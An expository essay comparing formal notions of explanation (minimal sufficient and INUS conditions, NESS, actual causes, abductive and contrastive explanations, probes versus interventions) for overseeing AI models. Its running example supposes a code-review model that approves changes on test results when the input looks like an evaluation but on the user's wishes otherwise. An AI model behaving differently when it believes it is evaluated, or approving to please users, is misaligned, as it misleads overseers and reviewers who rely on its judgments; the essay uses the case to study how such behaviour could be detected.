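# Which formal notion of explanation AI oversight should use: sufficient conditions, INUS conditions, actual causes and abductive explanations

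## What a claim about a model's reasoning says

Interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to explain why a trained model produces its outputs. Much of the interest in it comes from oversight, which means using evidence of how a model works to make decisions about it, such as approving it for use, monitoring it, investigating an incident or repairing a fault. People usually receive this evidence as a sentence containing "because". Suppose a company uses a language model to review proposed software changes. The model approves one, and an engineer who has studied the model reports, "It approved the change because the tests passed."

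The report can mean at least four different things:

- The tests guaranteed approval. Once they passed, nothing else about the input could have led to a rejection. A set of facts that guarantees an outcome, and stops doing so if any member drops out, is a minimal sufficient condition.
- The tests were part of what guaranteed approval. They were not enough alone, but some combination that was enough could not do without them, and other combinations might have served as well. The philosopher J. L. Mackie called such a part an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.
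- Approval would have failed without the tests. This is the but-for test. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl refined it into a definition of an actual cause, which allows some other facts to stay as they were while the candidate cause changes.
- A verifier can prove the guarantee. A verifier is a program that proves statements about other programs, in this case that every input with certain features gets the same output. A minimal set of such features is an abductive explanation, and *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) simply equates explanations with sets of this kind.

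The differences matter once someone acts on the report. If the tests guaranteed approval, the overseer can expect the same result for the next change that passes its tests. If the tests were only part of what guaranteed approval, the overseer has to find the other parts before expecting the same result. If this one change would not have been approved without the tests, the overseer can't yet conclude anything about the next change. No convention settles which of these the engineer meant, and *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* notes that interpretability itself has no accepted formal definition.

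The problem arises less often with ordinary software, because a programmer wrote each behaviour and can usually point to the line responsible. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that nobody can say precisely why a generative AI model picks one word over another, so developers struggle to rule out harmful behaviour in advance. He adds that watching a model from outside provides weak evidence about whether it is deceptive. He compares this to asking people whether they are terrorists, which can be informative but isn't reliable.

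### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Mechanistic interpretability looks for the causes of a model's behaviour inside the network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines it by four requirements on an explanation. The explanation must be model-level, meaning that it concerns the neural network and not the surrounding software, such as the sampling method or the tools the model can call. It must be ontic, meaning that the things it mentions really exist in the network. It must be causal-mechanistic, meaning that it traces every causal step to the outcome. And it must be falsifiable, meaning that it makes predictions that a test could refute.

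Their examples show how an explanation can meet one requirement and miss another. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" gives a chain of causes, but there is no aether. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" mentions only real things but leaves out the steps from the atoms to the weight. A forecast of ice cream sales based on shark attacks may be accurate without identifying what causes either.

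Many models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi class the reading of that passage as a system-level explanation, which falls outside their definition because they require explanations to be model-level. They do not mean this as a criticism, and they expect such readings to be useful in practice. But they also hold that only whole systems act in the world. Overseers have to answer for those actions, so they will often want system-level explanations that the definition excludes.

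It also leaves the word "because" undefined. Even if the engineer named real components, traced an unbroken chain from the test results to the approval, and made predictions that came true, the overseer would still not know whether the tests guaranteed the approval or the approval merely depended on them. Distinguishing these claims requires a way to write down what depends on what.

### Causal models and interventions

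A causal model does this with variables and equations that determine each variable's value from the values of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of Suzy, who may throw a rock at a window. Let Throw be 1 if she throws and 0 if not, and let Window be 1 if the window breaks and 0 if not. The simplest equation is Window = Throw. Factors outside the model, such as Suzy's mood, determine the value of Throw. A context is a setting of these outside factors, and in a model without loops it fixes the value of every variable. In a context where Suzy is angry enough to throw, Throw is 1, so Window is 1.

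To intervene on a variable is to force it to a chosen value while the other equations stay as they are. If somebody holds Suzy's arm, Throw becomes 0 whatever her mood, the equation for the window still applies, and the window stays whole. So the rock passes the but-for test. If Suzy does not throw and somebody breaks the window with a hammer, Window becomes 1 and Throw remains 0. The equation therefore works in only one direction. A correlation between thrown rocks and broken windows would not show this direction. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, write [X ← x]φ for "φ holds after an intervention that sets X to x". In their notation, the but-for claim about the rock is [Throw ← 0](Window = 0).

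Causal models of everyday things take a lot for granted. The encyclopedia's model of a gas grill calculates the flame from the gas level and the igniter, and assumes that there is oxygen. A causal model of a neural network needs far fewer such assumptions. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a study of a language model with 7 billion parameters at Google DeepMind, describes how the parts of a network correspond to the parts of a causal model. The input text is the context, the activations (the numbers that each layer passes on) and the final outputs are the variables, and the network's own calculations are the equations. To intervene, a researcher overwrites an activation and lets the rest of the calculation run forward.

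Anyone who has the network's weights has every equation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) remarks that, in this sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model. They can also measure and change its smallest variables with perfect precision, which nobody can do with weather, brains or economies. But they lack a description that people can understand, because the equations relate billions of numbers and none is labelled with a meaning such as "the tests pass".

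### Single cases, general claims and exclusion claims

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) separates token causation, which is between particular happenings ("The drought caused the famine"), from type causation, which is between kinds of happening ("Drowsy driving causes crashes"). *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) draws a similar line between local reasons, which account for a model's output on one input, and global reasons, which hold for all inputs in a domain. The engineer's report is about one approval, but a decision to use the reviewer on next year's code needs a claim about a domain.

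Experiments on networks often support a different claim from the one that researchers then make. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, show this for a model's refusals, with three questions that need increasingly strong evidence:

| Question | What a positive answer supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Do certain activations go along with refusal? | Refusal can be read off this layer | This layer computes refusal |
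| Does changing the activations change the rate of refusal? | Intervening here changes refusal under the conditions tested | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will hold for new jailbreaks |
| For this prompt, which the model wrongly answered, what change would have produced a refusal? | The change would have worked on this run | It would work on other inputs |

The engineer's report belongs in the last row, with its roles reversed, because it concerns what would have happened to this approval. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Their position is probably compatible with the perfect control that Geiger and colleagues describe, in which a researcher can always rerun the same prompt with one activation altered. The second run shows what the output would have been with a different activation, but not whether the original activation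 represented passing tests, which the report was about.

Overseers also ask for the opposite kind of claim, an exclusion claim, which is that some factor played no part. Examples are that the user's wishes did not sway the reviewer, or that it made no difference that the input looked like a test of the model. Exclusion claims are harder to establish. Chockler and Halpern define a variable Y as depending on X if, in some setting of all the other variables, changing X changes Y. One such setting proves that X can matter, but proving that X never matters requires covering every setting. Twenty other yes-or-no variables have more than a million possible settings, so a researcher who tries a hundred and sees no effect has not ruled out an effect in the rest.

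An exclusion claim about a single output is more modest, but whoever makes it must still say which other facts may change along with the excluded factor. The but-for test changes only that factor, while in an abductive explanation, every feature outside the chosen set can vary at once.

### The running example

A small case with known facts lets us compare the notions. The code-reviewing model receives three pieces of information. T is true if the tests pass, S is true if the user wants a yes, and E is true if the input looks like an evaluation of the model rather than real work. The model approves the change if (E and T) or (not E and S). Its decision therefore depends only on whether the tests pass when the input looks like an evaluation, and only on whether the user wants a yes when it doesn't.

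| T: tests pass | S: user wants a yes | E: looks like an evaluation | Model approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | yes |
| true | false | true | yes |
| false | true | true | no |
| false | false | true | no |
| true | true | false | yes |
| true | false | false | no |
| false | true | false | yes |
| false | false | false | no |

In the first row, the tests pass, the user wants a yes, the input looks like an evaluation, and the model approves. That approval is the explanandum, the fact to be explained.

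As a causal model, the example has one equation, the rule for approval. The context sets T, S and E, and none of the three depends on the others, so intervening on any of them means moving from one row to another. The domain is all eight rows unless someone restricts it, and a restriction can make the model's behavior look very different. For example, an overseer who samples only inputs that look like evaluations will see only the first four rows, where the model approves exactly when the tests pass.

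No real model comes with its rule written out like this. Because the example gives the full rule, if two notions of explanation disagree about the first row, the disagreement comes from the notions and not from missing evidence. But the table shows only behaviour, and two networks could produce the same eight answers through different internal steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gets the outputs right, from explanatory faithfulness, where its steps also match those inside the network.

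### Two demands on a notion of explanation

A notion of explanation for oversight should meet two demands. The first is that false claims should fail its test, but current practice often does not meet it. Researchers use automatic scores to judge written descriptions of what a network's internal features represent, and Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that these scores can be high even for random structure. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper on how to choose between explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research groups that analysed the same algorithmic task and each produced an apparently valid account of the same model. The two mechanisms were inconsistent with each other, so at least one false account had passed its makers' checks.

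The second demand is that a true claim should help the overseer decide what to do. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) counts an insight about a model as actionable if it informs decisions that people would not otherwise have taken and that have aims outside interpretability. An explanation can be true without meeting this demand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that every network always has one explanation available, a complete record of its calculation on the input. This record amounts to a formal proof that this input yields this output. It fully meets the first demand, but hardly anyone could use it to make a decision.

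Which explanation is useful also depends on the decision. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a mechanistic explanation is valuable because it shows how a behaviour could be changed, and that the right level of detail depends on the purpose. Someone repairing the code reviewer needs to know which part to alter, while someone deciding whether to approve it needs to know how it will treat changes that nobody has submitted yet. A correct explanation of why it accepted one change may be no help with the second decision.

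## Minimal sufficient conditions and INUS conditions

The code reviewer rejects a change that passes its tests if the user doesn't want a yes and the input doesn't look like an evaluation. So "It approved the change because the tests passed" is false on its simplest reading, that passing tests guarantee approval. In the first row of the table, passing tests can only have helped to guarantee the approval, together with something else. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what "helped to guarantee" means, which disagree about which facts caused this approval.

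### Finding the sufficient conditions

*Boolean Difference-Making*, by Baumgartner and Falk, defines a conjunction of facts Z₁ ∧ … ∧ Zₙ as a minimal sufficient condition of an outcome P if Z₁ ∧ … ∧ Zₙ → P holds throughout the domain and no shorter conjunction of the same facts implies P. For the code reviewer, "E and T and S" is sufficient for approval but not minimal, because E and T guarantee approval without S.

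No single fact guarantees approval. Checking every pair against the eight rows leaves three minimal sufficient conditions:

- **E and T:** the input looks like an evaluation and the tests pass.
- **Not-E and S:** the input doesn't look like an evaluation and the user wants a yes.
- **T and S:** the tests pass and the user wants a yes.

The model's rule, (E and T) or (not E and S), implies that "T and S" is also sufficient for approval, though this is easy to overlook because the rule doesn't mention that combination. If an input looks like an evaluation, T secures approval, and if it doesn't, S does. This is useful to an overseer, who may not be able to tell whether the model takes an input for an evaluation but can still predict approval if the tests pass and the user wants a yes.

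The full formula for approval joins all three conditions:

Approve ↔ (E ∧ T) ∨ (¬E ∧ S) ∨ (T ∧ S)

Deleting "T and S" leaves the formula correct, since the other two conditions cover both of its rows. Deleting either of the others makes the formula false. Without "E and T", for example, the formula would leave out the approval of a change that passes its tests in an apparent evaluation when the user doesn't want a yes. "T and S" therefore guarantees approval but is redundant in the formula. Whether it belongs on the list determines which facts count as causes.

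A person can check eight rows by hand, but for a real network, showing that a condition is sufficient over a domain requires a formal proof. Abductive explanations rely on such proofs.

### Mackie's account of a cause

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, discusses investigators who conclude that a short-circuit caused a house fire. On his account, they mean that the short-circuit, inflammable material nearby and the lack of a suitably placed sprinkler were together enough for the house to catch fire, and that the other two would not have been enough without the short-circuit. The short-circuit was not sufficient by itself, because the house would not have caught fire without the other two conditions. It was not necessary either, because an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight.

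Mackie formalizes this by letting A be the short-circuit, X the rest of its minimal sufficient condition, and Y all the other minimal sufficient conditions joined by "or". Then A is an INUS condition of the fire P if "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. In the code reviewer, T is an INUS condition of approval, with E as X and "not-E and S" as Y. S, E and not-E are INUS conditions too. INUS status is a general fact about the domain, and it doesn't settle what happened in a particular case.

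For a particular case, Mackie suggests that "A caused P" often makes four claims:

1. A is at least an INUS condition of P. The words "at least" let in simpler cases, such as an A that is sufficient alone.
2. A was present.
3. The factors in X were present.
4. Every minimal sufficient condition that does not contain A was absent.

The last claim, which we can call the no-rival clause, reflects how investigators work, since they have to rule out other sources of the fire. Under this clause, if lightning strikes a barn just as a tramp drops a burning cigarette into the straw, and either would have started the fire, neither counts as its cause. Mackie accepts this result. He thinks ordinary usage is unsettled about such cases, so a definition need not call either one the cause.

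The clause makes an exception for rival conditions that contain A. In Mackie's example, a cricketer who keeps wicket and bats well is injured during a match. He can't bat, and his substitute drops a catch he would have taken. Either of these alone would have lost the match, so two sufficient conditions were present. The injury is part of both, and Mackie still counts it as the cause of the defeat.

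All four claims are relative to what Mackie calls a causal field, the range of cases within which the cause is supposed to make a difference. Exposure to radiation can explain why a man has skin cancer now when he didn't before, but not why he has it when other men with the same exposure don't. The field plays the same role as what we have called the domain, and changing it changes the verdicts on the code reviewer. Among inputs that look like evaluations, E can't be a cause, because it is true of all of them. Among inputs where the user wants a yes, the formula reduces to "T or not-E", so passing tests are enough for approval on their own, and looking like an evaluation only makes approval harder to get.

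Mackie also explains how people can know that something is a cause without knowing the whole formula. The user's wishes and the look of the input are the same in the first and third rows, but the tests fail in the third. The model rejects the change in the third row, so no sufficient condition was present there. Any sufficient condition that doesn't include T would also have been absent from the first row, since nothing else differs. But the model approved the change in the first row, so some sufficient condition was present, and it must contain T. Someone who has never heard of S could learn this from two runs of the model by keeping everything else fixed.

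Mackie calls the resulting knowledge "gappy" because it leaves X and Y unspecified, and he notes two limits on it. A gappy law can explain an event that has happened, but it can't establish that a similar event will happen, because the unspecified factors may be missing next time. The comparison also shows that one factor matters, but not that the others are irrelevant, so it doesn't support an exclusion claim such as "the user's wishes played no part".

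### The verdicts on one approval

In the first row, T, S and E are all true, so the conditions "E and T" and "T and S" are present and "not-E and S" is absent. The verdicts here depend on which conditions are listed and on whether the definition has a no-rival clause.

| Test | T: tests pass | E: looks like an evaluation | S: user wants a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mackie's four claims, all three conditions listed | cause | not a cause | not a cause |
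| Mackie's four claims, "T and S" removed | cause | cause | not a cause |
| NESS test | cause | cause | cause |

With all three conditions on the list, only T passes, because it belongs to both of the conditions that were present, like the cricketer's injury. E fails because "T and S", which doesn't include it, was also present, and S fails because "E and T" was present. Mackie's four claims give the same result as the but-for test here, since changing one factor alone turns the approval into a rejection exactly when the other facts in the row don't guarantee approval without it.

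Drawing on an objection to Mackie, the philosophers Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May argued in 2001 that the list itself must contain nothing redundant. Their requirement removes "T and S". E then counts as a cause alongside T, because no condition left on the list was met without E. S still doesn't count, because the only remaining condition that includes it also requires not-E, which was false.

Mackie's definition of Y refers to all the other minimal sufficient conditions, which favours the longer list. But one of his examples fits only the shorter one. Smith and Jones commit a crime, and if they hadn't, the head of their organisation would have sent others. Mackie lists two sufficient conditions for the crime, their act with one set of circumstances and the absence of their act with another. Both sets of circumstances were present, and he concludes that the act was a cause. He seems to have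 missed that the two sets together guarantee the crime whatever Smith and Jones do. They form another minimal sufficient condition, which was present and doesn't contain the act, so the no-rival clause should have ruled the act out. The code reviewer example has the same structure, with E in place of the act.

The NESS test comes from the legal scholar Richard Wright, and lawyers use it to decide what caused a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) says that, under this test, a condition is a cause if it was necessary to make a set of existing conditions sufficient. The test doesn't include a no-rival clause, so E passes as part of "E and T", S passes as part of "T and S", and T passes as part of either.

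Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, also reads Mackie's own theory without the no-rival clause, partly because a backup cause then can't disqualify the real one. He points out that removing a fact from a sufficient condition is different from supposing it false. Removing E from "E and T" leaves only "the tests pass", which doesn't specify how the input looks and doesn't guarantee approval. Supposing E false gives a specific input, the one in the fifth row, which the model approves because the user wants a yes. E is therefore a cause under the NESS test even though it fails the but-for test.

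The verdict on S is the one an overseer might worry about, since it would mean that the model approved a change partly because the user wanted it to. It is also the least secure, because Wright requires the set of conditions to match a causal law, and merely guaranteeing the outcome may not be enough. Suppose a network first checks whether the input looks like an evaluation and then checks either the tests or the user's wishes. In the first row it would never check the user's wishes, so it would be odd to say that they caused anything. Another network might check all three pairs in parallel, so that "T and S" produced its own approval signal. The table shows only behaviour, so we can't use it to determine which of these networks we have.

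The case for counting E as a cause can also look weak, because in the first row E only determined which of two favourable facts the model used. In *A Regularity Theoretic Approach to Actual Causation*, Baumgartner discusses a switch that sends a signal along one of two routes to the same destination, and he denies that the switch causes the signal to arrive. That switch never affects whether the signal arrives. His definition does make E a cause of this approval, along with T, because E affects approval on other inputs. When the tests pass and the user doesn't want a yes, the model approves the change only if it looks like an evaluation.

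### Regularity without causation

Mackie's account is a regularity theory, which means it tries to define causation entirely by patterns in what happens. The main objection to such theories is that some patterns without exceptions aren't causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example that Mackie himself discussed in a 1974 book. Factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock, and workers in London then stop work. If nothing except the hour could have set off the hooters, their sounding guarantees that it is five o'clock, which, together with the arrangements in London, guarantees that the Londoners leave. The sounding of the hooters is therefore a non-redundant part of a sufficient condition for the Londoners' leaving, which makes it at least an INUS condition. But silencing the hooters wouldn't keep anyone in London at work, because the sounding and the leaving are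 effects of a common cause.

A related problem is that INUS conditions do not by themselves distinguish causes from effects. Mackie conceded in 1965 that, given some necessary and sufficient condition of A, if A is at least an INUS condition of P, then P is at least an INUS condition of A. In the code reviewer example, if the model approves a change that looks like an evaluation (E), the tests must have passed (T). Approval and E are together sufficient for T, but the approval did not make the tests pass. Mackie ended up treating causal priority as something his theory had to add.

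Graßhoff and May tried to meet the objection using only regularities. Mackie had removed redundant facts from each sufficient condition, and Graßhoff and May also removed redundant conditions from the list of sufficient conditions. Baumgartner and Falk illustrate the effect with a city that gets its power from a nuclear plant or, when there is wind, from a wind farm. An alarm sounds whenever either plant is out of operation. If the alarm is silent, both plants are running, so the city has power. Silence is therefore a minimal sufficient condition for power, although alarms don't generate electricity. But silence can be removed from the list, because the nuclear plant is already listed and is running whenever the alarm is silent. The nuclear plant has to stay on the list, because it can power the city while the wind farm is down and the alarm is sounding.

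Something similar could happen inside the code reviewer. Suppose a pattern L in its activations makes it write "all checks are green" in its comment. Passing tests switch L on, and so does a user's request for an encouraging tone (R). L affects the comment but not the decision. "E and L and not-R" is then a minimal sufficient condition for approval, since without R only passing tests could have switched L on. Graßhoff and May's requirement excludes this condition because "E and T" holds whenever it does and can also hold without it.

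This works only if T is among the variables. If a researcher had recorded L, R, E and S but not the test results, none of the recorded variables would make L redundant. Baumgartner therefore also requires permanence, meaning that a cause must remain non-redundant however many suitable variables anyone adds. He admits this may be hard to establish in practice, since it is a claim about every possible addition.

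It also works only if L and T differ on some inputs. If passing tests were the only thing that could switch L on, L and T would agree on every input. "(E and L) or (not-E and S)" would then fit the behaviour as well as the true rule, and pruning could not distinguish them. Baumgartner answers that effects in the real world have at least two alternative causes, so including more variables will distinguish the two rules. That is plausible for house fires, but it seems less safe to assume for a researcher who has a fixed set of test inputs and no example in which L and T differ.

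According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Holger Andreas and Mario Günther proposed a regularity theory in 2024 that handles more of the standard cases than Baumgartner's, and then showed that both theories face a deeper problem. Neither can define causation in wholly non-causal terms and also apply to the cases that philosophers usually discuss. To judge a particular case, Baumgartner has to assume that its description leaves no variable out, but to find the direction of causation, he has to be able to add variables until each effect has a second cause. He can't do this if a complete description contains an effect with only one cause. Andreas and Günther respond by taking the direction as given in each law, much as the equations of a causal model do, instead of trying to derive it.

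De Souter (2025), in *A reductive INUS theory of causation*, argues that even the strictest theory of this kind, which Baumgartner and Falk developed, can leave the causes undetermined in a complex case. Her example has two laws:

- B occurs if and only if Y₁ occurs, or A and X₁ both do.
- C occurs if and only if Y₂ occurs, or A, B and X₂ all do.

The condition "A, B and X₂" in the second law can be replaced with two conditions, "A, Y₁ and X₂" and "B and X₂ without Y₁". The new laws allow exactly the same combinations of events, because A must have occurred if B occurs without Y₁, and B occurs whenever Y₁ does. Both versions also pass every test for redundancy in Baumgartner and Falk's theory, but only the replacement makes the absence of Y₁ part of a cause of C. The usual reply, that the example is too simple to be realistic, doesn't work here because every condition already contains an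 independent factor that can switch it on or off, which is the kind of complexity that resolved earlier ambiguities.

De Souter's remedy is to add a condition from Jiji Zhang and Kun Zhang that a law use no more variables than it needs to determine the outcome. A, B, X₂ and Y₂ already determine whether C occurs, so the condition rules out the version that also includes Y₁. She has found no case where this remedy fails, but she has no proof that it always works.

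Researchers who study networks can avoid much of this dispute. They know the order in which a network performs its calculations, so they don't need to infer from regularities whether the approval caused the tests to pass. They can also overwrite L and see whether the decision changes. The objection matters to them when their only evidence is regularities, which is all that one of the most common interpretability methods produces.

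### Probes as evidence of regularity

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to recover information, such as whether a statement is true. If a probe succeeds, the information can be read off the activations, but the network may not use it. A probe trained on L would predict very well whether the tests had passed. In apparent evaluations it would also predict approval, even though L has no effect on the decision.

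Even a good probe usually falls short of a sufficient condition, because a sufficient condition allows no exceptions anywhere in the domain and probe accuracy is a success rate on a sample. To find out whether the network uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to intervene on the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two ways to do this. Amnesic probing removes the information from the activations, and a large drop in performance indicates that the network used it. Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another, to see whether the output moves towards that of the first input.

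Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with patching in a model that counts objects in pictures. They trained it on images containing one to ten black shapes until it made no mistakes on training or test images. The model is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and keeps a set of activations, called a token, for each patch. It passes the tokens through 12 layers and computes its answer from one extra token, the classification token.

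In the final layers, probes recovered the total count from the object tokens with more than 90% accuracy. But when Huang and Chang replaced those tokens with ones from an image with a different count, the model's answer stayed the same. In the middle layers, probes did much worse on the object tokens, yet copying a single one from an image of two objects into an image of one object changed the answer from one to two. Probes could recover the count from the classification token by the middle layers, again with about 90% accuracy, but replacing that token changed the answer only in the final layers. The patching results held across 20 pairs of images.

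The late object tokens resemble the Manchester hooters. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the classification token already encodes the answer by the final layers, and that the count in the object tokens no longer affects it. If so, the count in the object tokens predicts the model's answer because both come from earlier processing. The patching experiment supports this account only for the tokens Huang and Chang replaced. Even if replacing one token changes nothing, the others may still affect the answer, since they may carry the same information.

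A language model can show a less clear-cut version of the same gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of simpler features, and ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both rankings.

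Tiwari and colleagues then removed features and counted how many answers changed. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. The probe's overall direction does influence the model's answers, so, unlike the hooters, it is not causally irrelevant. Even when a probe picks out something the model uses, many of the features the probe relies on most have little effect on the model's answers.

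## Abductive explanations: sufficiency proved by a verifier

Abductive explanations require a proof of sufficiency that covers the whole domain. Claims of sufficiency based on samples are weaker, because a probe can be right on every input a researcher tries and wrong on the next one. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) defined abductive explanations using prime implicants, which in logic are minimal conditions that guarantee a formula is true.

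Suppose a model κ receives an input v and gives the output c. Let F be the domain and α a set of features. Then α is sufficient for the output if

∀x ∈ F: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ α) → κ(x) = c

In words, α is sufficient if every input in the domain that agrees with the actual input on the features in α gets the same output. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that is no longer sufficient if any feature is removed. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that outputs "flu" for a patient who sneezes, has a headache, weighs 70 kilograms and is 40 years old. If the sneezing and the headache form an abductive explanation, the network outputs "flu" for everyone with those two symptoms, whatever their weight and age.

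Abductive explanations are therefore the minimal sufficient conditions that the actual input meets. The first row of the code reviewer's table meets two such conditions, {T, E} and {T, S}, so its approval has two abductive explanations. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* describes the principle as "selected things being equal", because only the chosen features stay fixed.

### Samples and proofs

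Two widely used methods, Anchors and SIS, also look for sets of features that determine a prediction, but they test each set on sampled variations of the input. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) checked the resulting sets with a verifier in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. The sets that Anchors chose were sufficient for 25% of handwritten digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection. SIS did worse on all three. Both methods aim only for sets that are nearly sufficient, so they may have met their own goal, but an overseer can't treat their output as a guarantee.

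Dense sampling doesn't solve the problem either. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) studied networks that process each feature separately and add up the results. When they replaced each proof with a test on 1,000 evenly spaced values, only 31% of the resulting explanations were sufficient on one credit dataset and 25% on another. The sampled explanations were also shorter on average (2.7 features instead of 3.8 on the first dataset and 3.0 instead of 5.6 on the second), so choosing the shorter explanations would have meant choosing the unreliable ones.

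### What a verifier does

A neural network verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a description of outputs that should not occur. It tries to prove that no input in the set produces such an output, or to find a counterexample. To check whether {T, E} is sufficient, we would give it all inputs where T and E are true and ask whether the model rejects any of them.

The simplest technique replaces single numbers with ranges. Gomes and colleagues illustrate it with a tiny network whose inputs are a, which ranges from 0 to 0.7, and b, which ranges from 0.2 to 0.5. One hidden unit computes a + b and the other computes a − b, and each outputs 0 if its result is negative. The network's first output is the sum of the two hidden units, its second output is the first hidden unit minus the second, and it predicts the class with the larger output. For a = 0.7 and b = 0.2, the outputs are 1.4 and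 0.4, so the network predicts the first class.

To check whether a = 0.7 is enough for this result, we hold a fixed and let b take its whole range. The first hidden unit then lies between 0.9 and 1.2, and the second between 0.2 and 0.5. The first output is at least 1.1 and the second is at most 1.0, so this one calculation shows that the network predicts the first class for all of the infinitely many possible values of b.

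If we instead hold b at 0.2 and let a vary, the two output ranges overlap and the method is inconclusive. Here b really isn't enough, because both outputs equal 0.2 when a is 0. But ranges can also overlap when the guarantee holds, since the method may combine values that never occur together. In the first calculation, the range for the first output extended to 1.7, which would require b to be 0.5 for one hidden unit and 0.2 for the other.

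A verifier is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it can certify everything that is true. Range methods are sound but incomplete, so they never certify a false guarantee but can make an explanation longer than necessary. Exact solvers are also complete, but they are much slower. Gomes and colleagues calculate ranges first and call an exact solver only for the cases still undecided.

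### Finding an explanation by deletion

The standard algorithm starts with all the features fixed and tries to free them one at a time. If the verifier proves that the remaining features still guarantee the output, the freed feature stays out. Otherwise it goes back in. For the first row of the code reviewer's table, starting with S gives these steps:

| Feature to free | Features still fixed | Rows that agree with them | Result |
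|---|---|---|---|
| S | T, E | 1 and 2, both approvals | S stays out |
| E | T | 1, 2, 5 and 6, with a rejection in row 6 | E goes back |
| T | E | 1 to 4, with rejections in rows 3 and 4 | T goes back |

The algorithm returns {T, E}. If it tries to free E first, it checks {T, S}, which matches rows 1 and 5. Both are approvals, so E stays free. The algorithm then can't free T or S, so it returns {T, S}.

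Both answers are correct, but only {T, E} shows an overseer that the look of an evaluation was part of what guaranteed approval. An overseer who received only {T, S} could correctly predict many approvals without suspecting that the model treats apparent evaluations differently.

The domain matters even more than the order. Among inputs that look like evaluations, the only abductive explanation is {T}, so an overseer who verified the model on that domain would have a valid proof that passing tests guarantee approval there. The sixth row, which lies outside that domain, is a counterexample to the same claim about all inputs.

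In larger networks, the order also affects the length of the explanation. In Bassan and colleagues' 2025 experiments on handwritten digits, explanations averaged 153 pixels when the algorithm first tried to free the pixels to which the network was least sensitive, and 231 when it worked through the pixels in their original order. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that choosing a good order is circular, because it requires knowing which features matter, and the explanation was supposed to reveal that.

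Freeing several features at once would save time, but separate checks on each feature can't justify it. In the code reviewer, either S or E can be freed while the other stays fixed, but freeing both leaves only T fixed, which doesn't guarantee the output. *FAME* therefore bounds the combined effect of a group of features before freeing them.

### Contrastive explanations and duality

An abductive explanation answers "why this output?". A contrastive explanation answers "why not another one?" with a minimal set of features whose change can alter the output. Formally, β is a minimal set for which

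∃x ∈ F: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∉ β) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c

In the first row, {T} is a contrastive explanation because the model would reject if only the tests failed. The model still approves if only S or only E changes, but it rejects if both change, as in the sixth row. So {S, E} is the other contrastive explanation.

A contrastive explanation guarantees only that some change to its features will change the output if everything else stays the same. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* defines a stronger version that also lists which other features must stay fixed to guarantee the new output. For example, failing tests guarantee rejection as long as E stays true, whatever the user wants. If S and E both become false, rejection follows whether or not the tests pass. This version is more useful to someone who wants to block approvals like this one, because it specifies when the change will work.

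In *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa, so each kind determines the other. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with every set in the collection.

In the code reviewer example, a set that hits both {T} and {S, E} must contain T and at least one of S and E, so the minimal sets are the abductive explanations {T, S} and {T, E}. In the other direction, {T} hits both abductive explanations. A set without T must contain both S and E to hit them, so the only other minimal set is {S, E}.

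This works in general. If a set of fixed features includes no member of some contrastive explanation, every feature in that explanation is free to change in the way that alters the output, so the fixed features don't guarantee the output. If the set includes at least one member of every contrastive explanation, then no contrastive explanation is completely free, so no change to the free features can alter the output.

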